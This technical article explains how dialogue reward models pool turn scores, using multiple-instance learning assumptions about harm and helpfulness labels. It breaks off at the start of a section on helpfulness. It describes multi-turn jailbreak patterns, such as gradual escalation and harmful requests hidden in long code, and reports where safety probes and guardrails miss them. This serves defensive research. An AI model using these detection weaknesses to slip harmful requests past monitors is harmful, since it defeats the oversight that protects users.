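# Pooling over turns in dialogue reward models and the multiple-instance assumptions behind it

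## Conversation labels, turn scores and the multiple-instance assumptions

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a piece of text and returns a number for how good, or how harmful, that text is. Developers fit it to human judgements, then use its numbers as the reward when they train a chat assistant by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Many of those judgements cover a whole conversation. For example, a reviewer may mark it harmful or harmless, or a customer may give it four stars out of five. Training can benefit from a number for each turn, meaning each message in the conversation (here usually one reply by the assistant).

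Pooling over turns lets a reward model learn turn scores from conversation labels alone. The model scores every turn, a formula called the pooling rule combines the scores into a prediction of the conversation label, and training adjusts the turn scores to reduce the error in that prediction. Every pooling rule contains an assumption about how turns determine the label, so a rule that takes the worst turn produces different turn scores from one that takes the average, even with the same labels. Researchers have studied such assumptions since the 1990s as multiple-instance learning, mostly on molecules, images and documents.

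### Why the labels cover conversations

*ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that use software tools, describes a typical way to build a reward model. A linear layer is added to a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to turn its internal state into a single number. An outcome reward model, which scores only the finished product, takes that number at a special marker at the end of the text. A process reward model, which scores steps, takes it at markers after the steps. Training minimises binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, and the process model averages this loss over its markers. The two networks are almost identical, but the process model needs a label at every marker.

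Labelling every turn is expensive, which is the main reason to label whole conversations instead. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, describe step labels for reasoning models as prohibitively expensive to collect from people, whereas the correctness of a final answer is cheap to check. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, say it is hard to score the safety of each moment of an agent's behaviour and much easier to judge that a whole episode was unacceptable. Their examples include toxicity in conversational agents. They add that examples of bad episodes often accumulate without any organised labelling, for instance when chatbot users report toxic content. Users can file such a report without identifying the offending line.

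Turn scores are useful even though people naturally label whole conversations, because a single number for a long dialogue doesn't distinguish good turns from bad ones. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models try to calm a simulated user, describes this problem for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several attempts at the same task and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Standard GRPO gives every turn of a dialogue the same credit, so if one reply soothed the user and the next annoyed them, training makes both replies more likely or both less likely.

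*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) describes a method that represents each dialogue by the mean of its turn rewards and compares every turn with the group's mean, so that better turns get positive credit and worse ones negative. The average of a dialogue's turn credits exactly equals the credit the dialogue would have received as a whole, so turn rewards redistribute credit within a dialogue without changing its overall level. When only one dialogue-level reward is available, the method copies it to every turn and reduces to ordinary GRPO.

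Pooling is one of several ways to obtain those turn rewards. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a frozen large language model to read each session's transcript and divide a single feedback signal among the turns, then trains a small reward model on the result. That division depends on the language model's judgment of each transcript, whereas pooling relies on regularities across many labelled conversations and the assumption in the pooling rule.

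### Bags, instances and the mapping to conversations

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, introduced the problem with a story about a locksmith. Each staff member has a key chain with some key that opens the supply room. The staff hand over their chains but won't say which key works, and the locksmith cannot try the door, so he has to work out the required shape by comparing chains. Their real application was drug design. A molecule can fold into many shapes, usually only one or a few of which bind to the target, and a laboratory test shows only whether the molecule binds.

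In the vocabulary that later became standard, the key chain or molecule is a *bag* and the keys or shapes are its *instances*. Labels exist for bags only. For conversations the mapping is direct: the conversation is the bag, its turns are the instances, and the conversation label is the bag label. Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the turns, $f$ for the scorer, $s_t=f(x_t)$ for the score of turn $t$, and $g$ for the pooling rule. The predicted label is

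$$\hat y = g(s_1,\dots,s_n),$$

and for a yes-or-no label $y$ training minimises

$$L = -\,y\ln\hat y-(1-y)\ln(1-\hat y).$$

Jia and colleagues describe modern multiple-instance methods this way. The same scorer $f$ handles every turn of every conversation, which lets the locksmith's trick work. A polite greeting may open a harmful conversation, but greetings also open thousands of harmless ones, so a scorer that gave them a high badness score would get all of those wrong.

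*A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021) reports that Song and colleagues used multiple-instance learning in 2019 to infer the sentiment of single customer utterances from satisfaction labels on whole service dialogues. The 2021 paper's own model was also trained without utterance labels for sentiment or satisfaction. It classified utterances as negative, neutral or positive with 83.8% accuracy in dialogues about clothes and 61.6% in dialogues about make-up. The accuracy on clothes somewhat overstates how well the model did, because its F1 score there (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as perfect) was 90.1 for neutral utterances but only 58.4 for negative ones. Negative utterances are presumably what a company most wants to find.

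For reward modelling in general, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, worked out the correspondence formally. A trajectory $\xi$ is a sequence of steps, each a pair $x_t$ of the state the agent was in and the action it took. A person gives the whole trajectory a number, the return $G(\xi)$. Most earlier work assumed that people arrive at the return by adding up independent judgements of the steps,

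$$G(\xi)=\sum_t R(x_t),$$

where $R$ is the unknown reward. Early and colleagues let each judgement depend as well on a hidden state $h$, which accumulates over the trajectory and may stand for the evaluator's memory or mood:

$$G(\xi)=\sum_t R(x_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,x_t).$$

The method fits the reward function $R$, the update function $\delta$ and the starting value of the hidden state $h$ by minimising the squared difference between actual and predicted returns. This setup corresponds exactly to multiple-instance learning: the trajectory is an ordered bag, the state-action pairs are instances, the unseen rewards are instance labels, and the return is the bag label. In dialogue, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the assistant's next reply, and the return is the user's rating.

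One should not read too much into the match. It establishes that learning turn rewards from conversation ratings is a multiple-instance problem, but it has a sum built into it, and nothing in the mathematics says that people rate conversations by summing. (Early and colleagues tested their models on simulated navigation and landing tasks with computer-generated labels, so there is no evidence about dialogue in that paper either way.)

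### Pooling scores and pooling embeddings

A network can pool in two places, and only one of them gives turn scores. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) separates them by what the network computes for each instance. In the instance-based approach, it computes a score between 0 and 1, and the pooling rule combines the scores. In the embedding-based approach, it computes a vector, called an embedding. The pooling rule combines the vectors into a single vector for the bag, and a further layer turns that into the bag's score, so individual turns never get their own scores.

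*Dual-stream Maximum Self-attention Multi-instance Learning* (2020) reports that the embedding approach generally predicts bag labels more accurately but makes it hard to tell which instances triggered the prediction. A team that tunes its reward model for accuracy on conversation labels could easily choose this approach and be left without turn scores for reinforcement learning.

One can try to recover turn rewards after training by scoring the conversation up to and including a turn, then subtracting the score of the conversation before that turn. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) does this with a reward model fitted to labels on conversations or segments of conversations. Early and colleagues tried the same subtraction on a network that predicts only the return, and found that it often gave poor rewards. They suggest this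 is likely because training did not use the step rewards, so no error corrected them.

Even with true instance scores, accuracy on bags is a poor guide to accuracy on instances. *Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), shows why with a small calculation. Suppose that one bad turn makes a conversation harmful, and that the scorer wrongly flags 1% of the turns in every harmless conversation. It then labels 99% of those turns correctly but misclassifies every one of those conversations. In a harmful conversation, by contrast, once the scorer has found one truly harmful turn, it can mislabel all the others and still classify the conversation correctly. The survey also reports, from earlier comparisons, that the best method for bags is rarely the best for instances. This is a problem for reward models because conversation labels are usually the only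 labels available for testing.

### The standard assumption

Dietterich and colleagues built a particular link between instances and bags into their definition. Let $y_t$ be 1 if instance $t$ is positive and 0 if not, and let $Y$ be the bag label. Then

$$Y=\max(y_1,\dots,y_n)=y_1\lor y_2\lor\dots\lor y_n .$$

A bag is positive if and only if at least one instance is positive. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, call this the standard assumption, and Carbonneau and colleagues call the positive instances *witnesses*. In dialogue, the conversation is the bag and the assistant's replies are the instances. For example, an assistant gives four sensible replies about garden pests and one that tells the user how to poison the neighbour's dog. A reviewer marks the conversation harmful, and the reply about the dog is the witness.

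Under this formula, a harmless label gives much more information about individual turns than a harmful one. If $Y=0$, every $y_t$ must be 0, so a harmless label on a five-turn conversation determines all five turn labels. If $Y=1$, at least one turn is harmful, which leaves $2^5-1=31$ possible ways to label the five turns. For a twenty-turn conversation, there are 1,048,575. These figures are derived by counting, without any data.

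Harmless turns therefore need to appear in harmless conversations for the model to learn that they are harmless. If an assistant gives harmful replies only after the user asks for a role-play, and the dataset contains no harmless role-plays, then the reply "Sure, let's begin the scene" occurs only in positive bags. The labels alone give no way to distinguish it from the real witness two turns later. Jia and colleagues state a condition that rules out such cases: for any set of negative instances, the ratio of its frequency in positive bags to its frequency in negative bags must stay below some fixed bound.

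### When several turns settle the label

One turn often does not determine a conversation's label. Foulds and Frank collect the proposed alternatives to the assumption that it does, and most have a recognisable counterpart in conversation.

Under the *collective assumption* all instances contribute equally, and the probability that the bag has label $c$ is the average over its instances:

$$\Pr(c\mid \text{bag})=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Pr(c\mid x_t).$$

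The collective assumption treats the instances in a bag as a sample from a larger population that belongs to the bag, and the label depends on that population's average. A student's rating of a tutoring session may come close to this, since the explanations she happened to get are a sample of how well the tutor explains things, and no single explanation determines her rating. Carbonneau and colleagues use "collective" more broadly, for every assumption in which more than one instance defines the label. The broader sense is more useful for conversations, and the average is its simplest case.

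The *weighted collective assumption* lets some instances count for more. It gives each instance a positive weight $w(x_t)$:

$$\Pr(c\mid \text{bag})=\frac{\sum_t w(x_t)\Pr(c\mid x_t)}{\sum_t w(x_t)}.$$

In a support chat, the reply that diagnoses the fault would get a large weight and "Thanks for waiting" a small one. Foulds and Frank point out that large weights on positive instances and near-zero weights on the rest reproduce the standard assumption very closely, and equal weights give the simple average. *Mapping the Internet* (Mandlík, 2020) therefore treats the weighted version as connecting the standard assumption and the simple average.

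A *threshold* assumption requires a minimum number of positive instances, $\sum_t y_t\ge k$. The survey by Carbonneau and colleagues gives the example of a traffic jam, which takes more than one car. In a conversation, a user might ignore one condescending remark but report the assistant after the fourth. Foulds and Frank also describe a variant with both a lower and an upper limit. It would suit clarifying questions, since one or two improve a conversation but seven make it worse.

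Sometimes the label depends on a combination of different things. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning*, describe this as generalised multi-instance learning, in which a bag is positive only if it contains an instance of every required concept. Foulds and Frank illustrate it with beach photographs, which need a patch of sand and a patch of water, since sand alone could be a desert and water alone the open sea. Take a chatbot that writes to a customer. In one turn it says that it speaks for her bank, which may be true, and in another it asks for a password, which may be a routine login. Together they make a scam. If $y_t^{(c)}$ is 1 when turn $t$ contains concept $c$, the several-concepts assumption reads

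$$Y=1\iff \text{for every required } c \text{ there is a turn } t \text{ with } y_t^{(c)}=1 .$$

Unlike the others, this case is a problem for turn scores, because a single badness score per turn cannot show that a turn is dangerous only in combination with something else. The model would need one score per concept. With a single score per turn, any pooling rule would require at least one innocent-looking turn to be scored as bad.

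Zhou and colleagues admit that it is generally difficult to tell which assumption holds for a real task. Accuracy on bag labels is a weak test. Dietterich and colleagues first demonstrated the standard assumption on the musk data, where the task is to predict whether a molecule smells of musk, and their best algorithm got 89% right. Foulds and Frank list several later methods that did not follow the assumption and still had very competitive results on the same data. If a wrong assumption about the instances can predict bag labels that well, a good fit to conversation labels does not show that the turn scores are right. An independent reason to believe the assumption has to come from what the label means.

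### Which class is the positive one

Swapping the labels changes the meaning of the standard assumption, as Foulds and Frank warn. This mistake is easy to make with conversations because the same dataset may use "harmful" as its label in one file and "acceptable" in another.

Let $b_t$ mean "turn $t$ is bad". The belief that one bad turn spoils the conversation is

$$\text{bad conversation}\iff b_1\lor b_2\lor\dots\lor b_n .$$

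Negate both sides and the "or" becomes an "and":

$$\text{good conversation}\iff \lnot b_1\land \lnot b_2\land\dots\land \lnot b_n .$$

Saying that a conversation is harmful if and only if at least one turn is harmful is equivalent to saying that it is harmless if and only if every turn is harmless. Jia and colleagues use this equivalence explicitly. Their weakest-link principle holds that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is correct. To fit this principle to the standard multiple-instance assumption, they make "contains an error" the positive class.

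If "good" is the positive class instead, the same "or" rule means that a single good turn makes the whole conversation good. This can be a reasonable assumption, since a user who has spent an hour on a broken printer may forgive four useless suggestions if the fifth works. But it is close to the opposite of a safety reviewer's assumption that one bad turn is enough to make a conversation bad. In code, the two differ only in whether the maximum is taken over badness or quality.

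The same holds for scores between 0 and 1. Let $b_t$ now be the badness of turn $t$, the probability that it is harmful or wrong, and let its quality be $q_t=1-b_t$. Then

$$\min_t q_t = 1-\max_t b_t,\qquad \prod_t q_t = 1-\Bigl[1-\prod_t(1-b_t)\Bigr],\qquad \frac1n\sum_t q_t = 1-\frac1n\sum_t b_t .$$

The expression in square brackets is the *noisy-OR*, the probability that at least one turn is bad, assuming turns are independent. If turns are scored for quality instead of badness, the noisy-OR becomes a product and the maximum becomes a minimum. Only the mean remains a mean, so a developer can ignore which class is positive when averaging but not when taking the maximum.

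### Two conversations in numbers

Two invented conversations, each with five replies, illustrate the differences. In Conversation A, the third reply contains harmful advice, and a reviewer labelled the conversation harmful. In Conversation B, the assistant helps with code. Its third suggestion is poor but the rest are good, and the user rated the conversation helpful.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Worst turn | Mean | All turns together |
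|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, badness | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 (max) | 0.22 | 0.854 (noisy-OR) |
| B, quality | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 (min) | 0.74 | 0.156 (product) |
| B, as badness | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.70 (max) | 0.26 | 0.844 (noisy-OR) |

For A, the maximum and the noisy-OR match the reviewer's label, but the mean of 0.22 wrongly indicates a fairly safe conversation. For B, the mean matches the user's label, while the minimum and the product both predict an unhelpful conversation.

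The conversations in the first and third rows are nearly the same, with one bad reply in the middle of four decent ones, and their noisy-OR scores are within 0.01 of each other. Yet one is labelled bad and the other good. Neither label is a mistake, because the reviewer and the user were answering different questions. No pooling rule that uses only the five turn scores and applies the same cut-off to both conversations can comfortably match both labels.

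### How the error reaches a turn

When the prediction disagrees with the label, training adjusts the scorer by backpropagation, which traces the error backwards through the network and requires a pooling rule that one can differentiate (piecewise is enough, as Mandlík notes, which lets the maximum in). By the chain rule, the error arrives at the score of turn $t$ as a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial s_t}.$$

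The factor $\partial L/\partial\hat y$ measures how wrong the prediction for the conversation was, and it is the same for all turns. The factor $\partial g/\partial s_t$ measures how much the pooled value changes when the score of turn $t$ changes slightly. Only this second factor, which comes from the pooling rule, can make the correction differ between turns. The gradient for the scorer's parameters $\theta$ is the sum over turns, $\sum_t (\partial L/\partial s_t)(\partial s_t/\partial\theta)$.

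With cross-entropy and a positive label, the shared factor is $-1/\hat y$. For Conversation A, with harmful as the positive class, it is $-1.25$ under the maximum, $-1.17$ under the noisy-OR and $-4.55$ under the mean. Because the factor is negative, training raises the badness scores, and it does so strongly under the mean even though the right turn already has the highest score. For Conversation B, with helpful as the positive class, the factor is $-1.35$ under the mean, $-3.33$ under the minimum and $-6.43$ under the product. The minimum and the product therefore create strong pressure to raise the quality scores, including the third reply's 0.3, even though that reply really was poor and its score may have been accurate.

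## When one turn decides a harm label

A reviewer who marks a conversation harmful can usually point to the reply that made it so. To get from there to the standard multiple-instance assumption, under which a conversation is harmful if and only if at least one turn is, one needs four premises:

1. Reviewers have to decide whether anything harmful occurs in the conversation, not how much harm occurs or whether the good outweighs it.
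2. Whenever a conversation contains harm, some turn is harmful when read together with the turns before it.
3. Good turns do not offset a harmful one.
4. Later turns do not undo it.

Let $h_t$ be 1 if turn $t$ is harmful given its prefix, and 0 otherwise. The first two premises imply that if the label is "harmful", then some $h_t=1$. The first, third and fourth imply the converse, that if some $h_t=1$, the label is "harmful" whatever else the conversation contains. Together, the four premises give the assumption $Y=\max_t h_t$. Researchers seldom state these premises, so one has to check them against the rules that reviewers and automated judges actually follow.

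### Any harm, or harm on balance

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 conversations in which paid crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's assistants misbehave. After each conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the assistant "say something bad". One bad reply is enough to succeed at this, even if the others were sensible.

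The team also scored each reply separately, using a preference model trained on workers' choices of the more harmful of two replies. The model took a reply and everything before it as input and returned a harmlessness score. The team used the lowest of these scores as the conversation's score. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this minimum as a field in the published dataset.

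The same data therefore contain both a whole-dialogue rating and a worst-turn score, and low minimum scores generally go with high ratings of success. Ganguli and colleagues also tried the mean and found no significant change in their results. This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because most of the conversations had only one to four turns, which leaves the mean and the minimum little room to differ, and because the main results compared assistants with one another. They did not test whether the mean or the minimum matched the workers' ratings better.

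Other schemes label each response in context. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model label 1,674 replies by the companion app Replika as harmful or harmless, given the simulated user's preceding message. Anyone using these turn labels must still choose how to combine them. When a reviewer labels a whole dialogue instead, the reviewer does the combining. If the question was "Does the assistant say anything harmful?", one harmful reply is enough to make the dialogue harmful. If it was "Is this conversation safe?", some reviewers will look for one bad reply and others will form an overall impression.

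One might object that "harmful" is too unsettled for the first premise to mean much. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses. All eight classed 918 as failed attacks and 10 as successful. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had judged successful attacks. The success rate also depended on the cut-off. On a five-point harm scale, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only the top score did.

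These disagreements are about which replies count as harmful, not how replies combine to determine a conversation's label, so the standard assumption still holds. But they make training harder. A reviewer who overlooks one bad reply and marks the conversation harmless in effect labels that reply harmless too. Such errors are probably common. When Ganguli and colleagues had three more people rate a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect) was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no.

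### Finding the harm in a turn

The second premise holds only if reviewers can read the earlier turns when they judge a reply. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming a deep attachment to a role-playing chatbot. He asked it, in effect, what would happen if he came home to it right then, and it answered with affectionate encouragement. The reply contains no toxic word, but anyone who has read the earlier messages can identify it as harmful.

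Juneja and Lomidze found the same pattern on a larger scale. They classed 90.9% of Replika's replies as supportive or mirroring, and 15.2% of all replies as harmful. But when the simulated user had just expressed an intention to do something risky, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. The app wrote "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you" to a simulated user with depression who was withdrawing from other people. The same message would be kind to someone nervous about travelling alone.

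The scorer therefore needs the prefix, and the turn score becomes $s_t=f(x_1,\dots,x_t)$. But the last turn's prefix is the entire conversation, so a scorer could base that turn's score on the whole conversation and make the last turn the witness, even if that turn was "You're welcome". Every possible label would then trivially fit the standard assumption, and the turn scores would be useless as rewards.

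We can avoid this by restricting $h_t$ to whether the assistant should have given this reply, considering what came before. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric of roughly this kind to train models that read both images and text. A judge model scores the safety of each reply from −3 to 3, giving −2 to a reply that is innocently worded but conveys something harmful in the context of the full conversation. "You're welcome" would not get a −2 just because an earlier reply was harmful. Under this restriction the premise can be false, and it is false for some kinds of harm that build up over many turns.

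### Good turns and later corrections

The third premise is the most intuitive. Four sensible replies about garden pests don't make up for the one about poisoning the neighbour's dog. Zhu and colleagues' rubric partly reflects this by scoring helpfulness separately, so being useful doesn't raise an answer's safety score. But their formal objective only requires the average safety score over the turns to stay above a threshold, and an average can hide one harmful reply, as in Conversation A.

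The TAD-Align paper compares three ways of weighting the turn scores in the training reward. One weights all turns equally, and another uses the lowest safety score. The third, the paper's own method, gives more weight to turns where the model's sampled replies vary in safety and are unsafe on average.

| Turn weighting in the reward | Unsafe replies to attacks | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
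|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 29.5% | 0.535 | 0.274 |
| Lowest safety score | 10.4% | 0.526 | 0.520 |
| TAD-Align | 28.1% | 0.582 | 0.632 |

The worst-turn reward wins by a wide margin in the first column of results, which is the closest to an ordinary harm label because the judge only had to call each reply safe or unsafe. The safety win rate measures more than the absence of harm, since it comes from pairwise comparisons with a rubric that gives a bare refusal 0 and a well-explained one up to 3. The experiment supports using the worst turn as a training signal for avoiding harm. It doesn't test whether turn scores can be inferred from conversation labels, because a judge supplied the turn scores.

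A working safety filter gives the best counterexample to the third premise. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, built a gate that stops assistants from helping users manipulate a partner or friend. It gives each turn a risk score $r_t$ and keeps a running total that fades over time:

$$c_t=\max(0,\;0.85\,c_{t-1}+r_t).$$

The gate closes if the turn's score $r_t\ge 5$, if the running total $c_t\ge 6$, or if the turn has certain severe labels or combinations of labels. Protective advice counts −1 and a refusal −4, so good turns offset risky ones. Three turns that each score 3 give totals of 3, 5.55 and 7.72, and the third closes the gate. If a refusal follows the first of these turns, the totals are 3, 0, 3 and 5.55, and the gate stays open.

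This only shows that good turns can offset mildly harmful ones. A refusal is evidence that the conversation isn't turning into a manipulation campaign, so it makes sense to lower the risk estimate. But a single turn scoring 5 closes the gate for the rest of the conversation, whatever came before. For severe turns, Tan and colleagues' design therefore follows the standard assumption exactly.

The fourth premise is compatible with another instruction in the rubric of Zhu and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Under that instruction, the judge should treat a response as harmless if it identifies and corrects dangerous advice from an earlier turn. Suppose an assistant recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller in turn 2 and withdraws the advice in turn 4. The instruction makes $h_4=0$, which is sensible, since a judge might otherwise penalise turn 4 for mentioning the overdose.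 It doesn't change $h_2$, so the maximum over the conversation is still 1 and the conversation is still labelled harmful.

It is harder to say whether a reviewer of the whole conversation should label it harmful. If the correction came before the user took the pills, the reviewer could reasonably decide that no harm was done. The answer depends on whether a correction can still prevent the harm. An apology doesn't make the user forget an address the assistant has revealed, but bad advice does damage only if someone acts on it, and ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong line of code, are usually even easier to repair. The fourth premise is therefore safe to assume for disclosures, dangerous instructions and abuse, but doubtful for advice that the assistant withdraws in time. One sentence in the labelling guidelines could settle the matter by stating whether a timely correction changes the conversation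 label.

### Harm from many turns together

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a precise definition of conversations that turn-by-turn checks miss. Let $g(x_t)$ be a risk score for a turn on its own and $G(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ a score that also uses the history. The conversation violates the policy, and yet

$$\max_t g(x_t)<\tau \qquad\text{while}\qquad \max_t G(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\ge\theta,$$

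where $\tau$ and $\theta$ are the alarm thresholds. Both expressions take a maximum, and only the scorer differs. Accumulating harm thus defeats the maximum over isolated turns, but not necessarily the maximum over turns read in context.

Some answers are harmful only in combination. A user might ask an assistant where a woman works, which gym she goes to and when her shift ends. Each answer may be acceptable on its own, but together they let the user find and follow her. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo, 2024) allows the harmful output to be a series of answers that are dangerous together.

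For turns scored in isolation, the several-concepts assumption is the right one, because a conversation is harmful only if it contains every required piece. For turns scored in context, the standard assumption works again, because the assistant should have declined to supply the last missing piece. The witness is then the answer that supplied that piece. If the user had asked in a different order, another turn would be the witness for the same harm. That is acceptable for training an assistant, which has to decide at each turn whether to go on, but the score doesn't measure how dangerous that piece of information is.

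**Reinforcement over many mild turns.** Suppose a user believes that his neighbour sends him messages through a porch light, and each evening the assistant calls this an interesting pattern and asks what he saw next. A reviewer could excuse any one of these replies, but forty of them may leave the user far more convinced of his belief than he was.

The standard assumption still fits if some reply crosses a line in context. Once the user writes that he has stopped sleeping to watch the light, "What did you see next?" is a failure by itself. The results of Juneja and Lomidze suggest that such replies are common in companion apps, perhaps too common for an any-turn label to be useful. If each reply independently had a 15.2% chance of being harmful, $1-0.848^{15}$, or about 92%, of fifteen-reply conversations would contain at least one harmful reply. The true figure would be lower because harmful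 replies cluster, with rates from 0% to 62.5% depending on the scenario. Even so, an any-turn label would barely distinguish one long companion conversation from another.

If no single reply is harmful on its own, the second premise fails. A threshold assumption fits better, where the conversation is harmful once it contains at least $k$ mildly reinforcing turns. Tan and colleagues' running total is a soft version of this, and noisy-OR pooling also rises over many mild turns. The average is a poor choice because unrelated turns dilute it. If twelve of twenty turns are reinforcing, the average is 0.6. If the user then spends a hundred turns on recipes, it drops to 0.1, although his belief about the porch light may be as firm as before.

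*TRACE* (2026) argues that training objectives for single responses cannot by themselves limit the risk that a dialogue accumulates, however well the model separates good responses from bad. Its own method still uses only single-turn preference data, with extra weight on particular tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Across five models and seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the average attack success rate was 28.98%, compared with 52.81% for earlier methods. Earlier methods had therefore not reached the apparent limit of single-turn supervision.

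Tan and colleagues compared their gate with three general-purpose filters that classify turns without keeping a running total. Across four assistants, 23% to 30% of conversations still contained harmful help with the best of these filters, compared with 0% to 5% with the gate. The running total may not explain the whole difference, because the gate also uses labels written specifically for manipulation in relationships.

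Conversation length can also make a pooling rule that adds up risk look better than it is. In CoSafe, a collection of multi-turn attacks, every conversation in the gradual-attack class has three user turns and every one in the comparison class has one. Mishra and colleagues point out that counting turns separates the two classes perfectly. A rule that adds up risk would therefore do very well on these data even if its turn scores were meaningless. In Mishra and colleagues' own benchmark, harmful and harmless conversations all have eight turns.

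### Evidence from probes that pool over tokens

If one passage decides a harm label, averaging should fail when that passage is a small part of a long text. Studies of activation probes test something close to this. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, usually one vector per token, and pools over tokens to classify the whole text. The instances are tokens instead of turns, so the results apply to dialogue only by analogy.

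McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of pooling in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The plain mean, an average weighted by the token scores (softmax) and an average with learned weights (attention) did best and differed little. The maximum, the last token's score and the highest average in a sliding window did worse overall, though the maximum and the sliding window did nearly as well as the top three on one medical dataset.

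This is weaker evidence against the maximum than it seems, because the label was "high-stakes" rather than "harmful". An interaction was high-stakes if it could have serious consequences, which is true of a proper conversation about chest pain. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that such labels often depend on the whole context, which makes them closer to the collective assumption. Their attention probe also failed on a more localised harm, as one would expect. Its score dropped when a request for help harassing people came after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

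Park and colleagues also got their best result with the mean of the token scores. Their system, GAUGE, is designed to detect hidden emotional escalation in chatbot replies. At each token of a reply, it records the probabilities the language model assigns to words from an emotion lexicon, then compares them with a direction learned from dialogues labelled safe or harmful. Park and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the token scores to one number per dialogue, so that they could compare GAUGE with ordinary classifiers on DiaSafety, a dataset of mostly context-dependent harms. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random harmful dialogue scores above a random safe one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

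The mean scored 0.670, a percentile 0.652, the minimum 0.641 and the average of the top few tokens 0.627. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, scored 0.588. The top-few average scored lowest of the four pooling methods, although it is the closest to a maximum. But GAUGE learns its harmful direction from token averages, which may favour the mean at test time. Despite the word "escalation", it also pools over the tokens of a reply, so the comparison provides no evidence about harm that builds up over turns.

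Results differ on long inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes and set all the alarm thresholds without long prompts. They then tested the probes on inputs that included multi-turn conversations and harmful requests buried in huge amounts of ordinary code. All figures in the table are error rates.

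| Pooling over tokens | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, multi-turn | False alarms, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Hard maximum, also used in training | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 3.28% |
| Hard maximum on a probe trained with attention | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 70.49% |
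| Highest attention-weighted average in a ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |

The mean missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because a few high-scoring tokens barely change the average. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score 5, among 899,800 harmless tokens that score −1. The mean is −0.9987, compared with −1 without the request. Attention can in principle pick out the request, but its weights must add up to one over the entire prompt. For the 200 tokens to get half the total weight, each needs about 4,500 times the weight of a harmless token, compared with 9 times in a prompt of 2,000 tokens. Training on short prompts doesn't push a probe to learn such large differences. In Kramár and colleagues' figures, attention raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed 88% of attacks, although they describe its weakness there as overtriggering. An attention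 probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.34%, but took 22 times as much compute to train.

The hard maximum has the opposite weakness. The more harmless tokens a prompt contains, the more likely one of them is to get a high score by accident. Averaging within a short window before taking the maximum made such errors less common while keeping most of the sensitivity. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar benefit in probes trained on labels for whole exchanges. Softmax weighting in the loss and smoothing of token scores each improved performance, and combining them worked best.

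The multi-turn columns are closer to the problem of dialogue rewards. Each attack begins innocently and becomes explicitly malicious, so it contains a witness by construction. The harmless conversations discuss security in a similar way but never turn malicious. Mean pooling missed 63% of the attacks. Applying a hard maximum to a probe trained with attention cut the misses to 2.7% but raised false alarms on the harmless conversations to 70%. A probe that also used the maximum in training had only 3.3% false alarms but missed 30.5% of the attacks. Turn scores trained under one pooling rule may therefore not work under another.

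## Why one turn seldom decides a helpfulness label

Someone who rates a conversation for helpfulness usually judges whether the conversation as a whole was worth having. The standard multiple-instance assumption can treat either "helpful" or "unhelpful" as the positive class, but both choices fail on simple cases.
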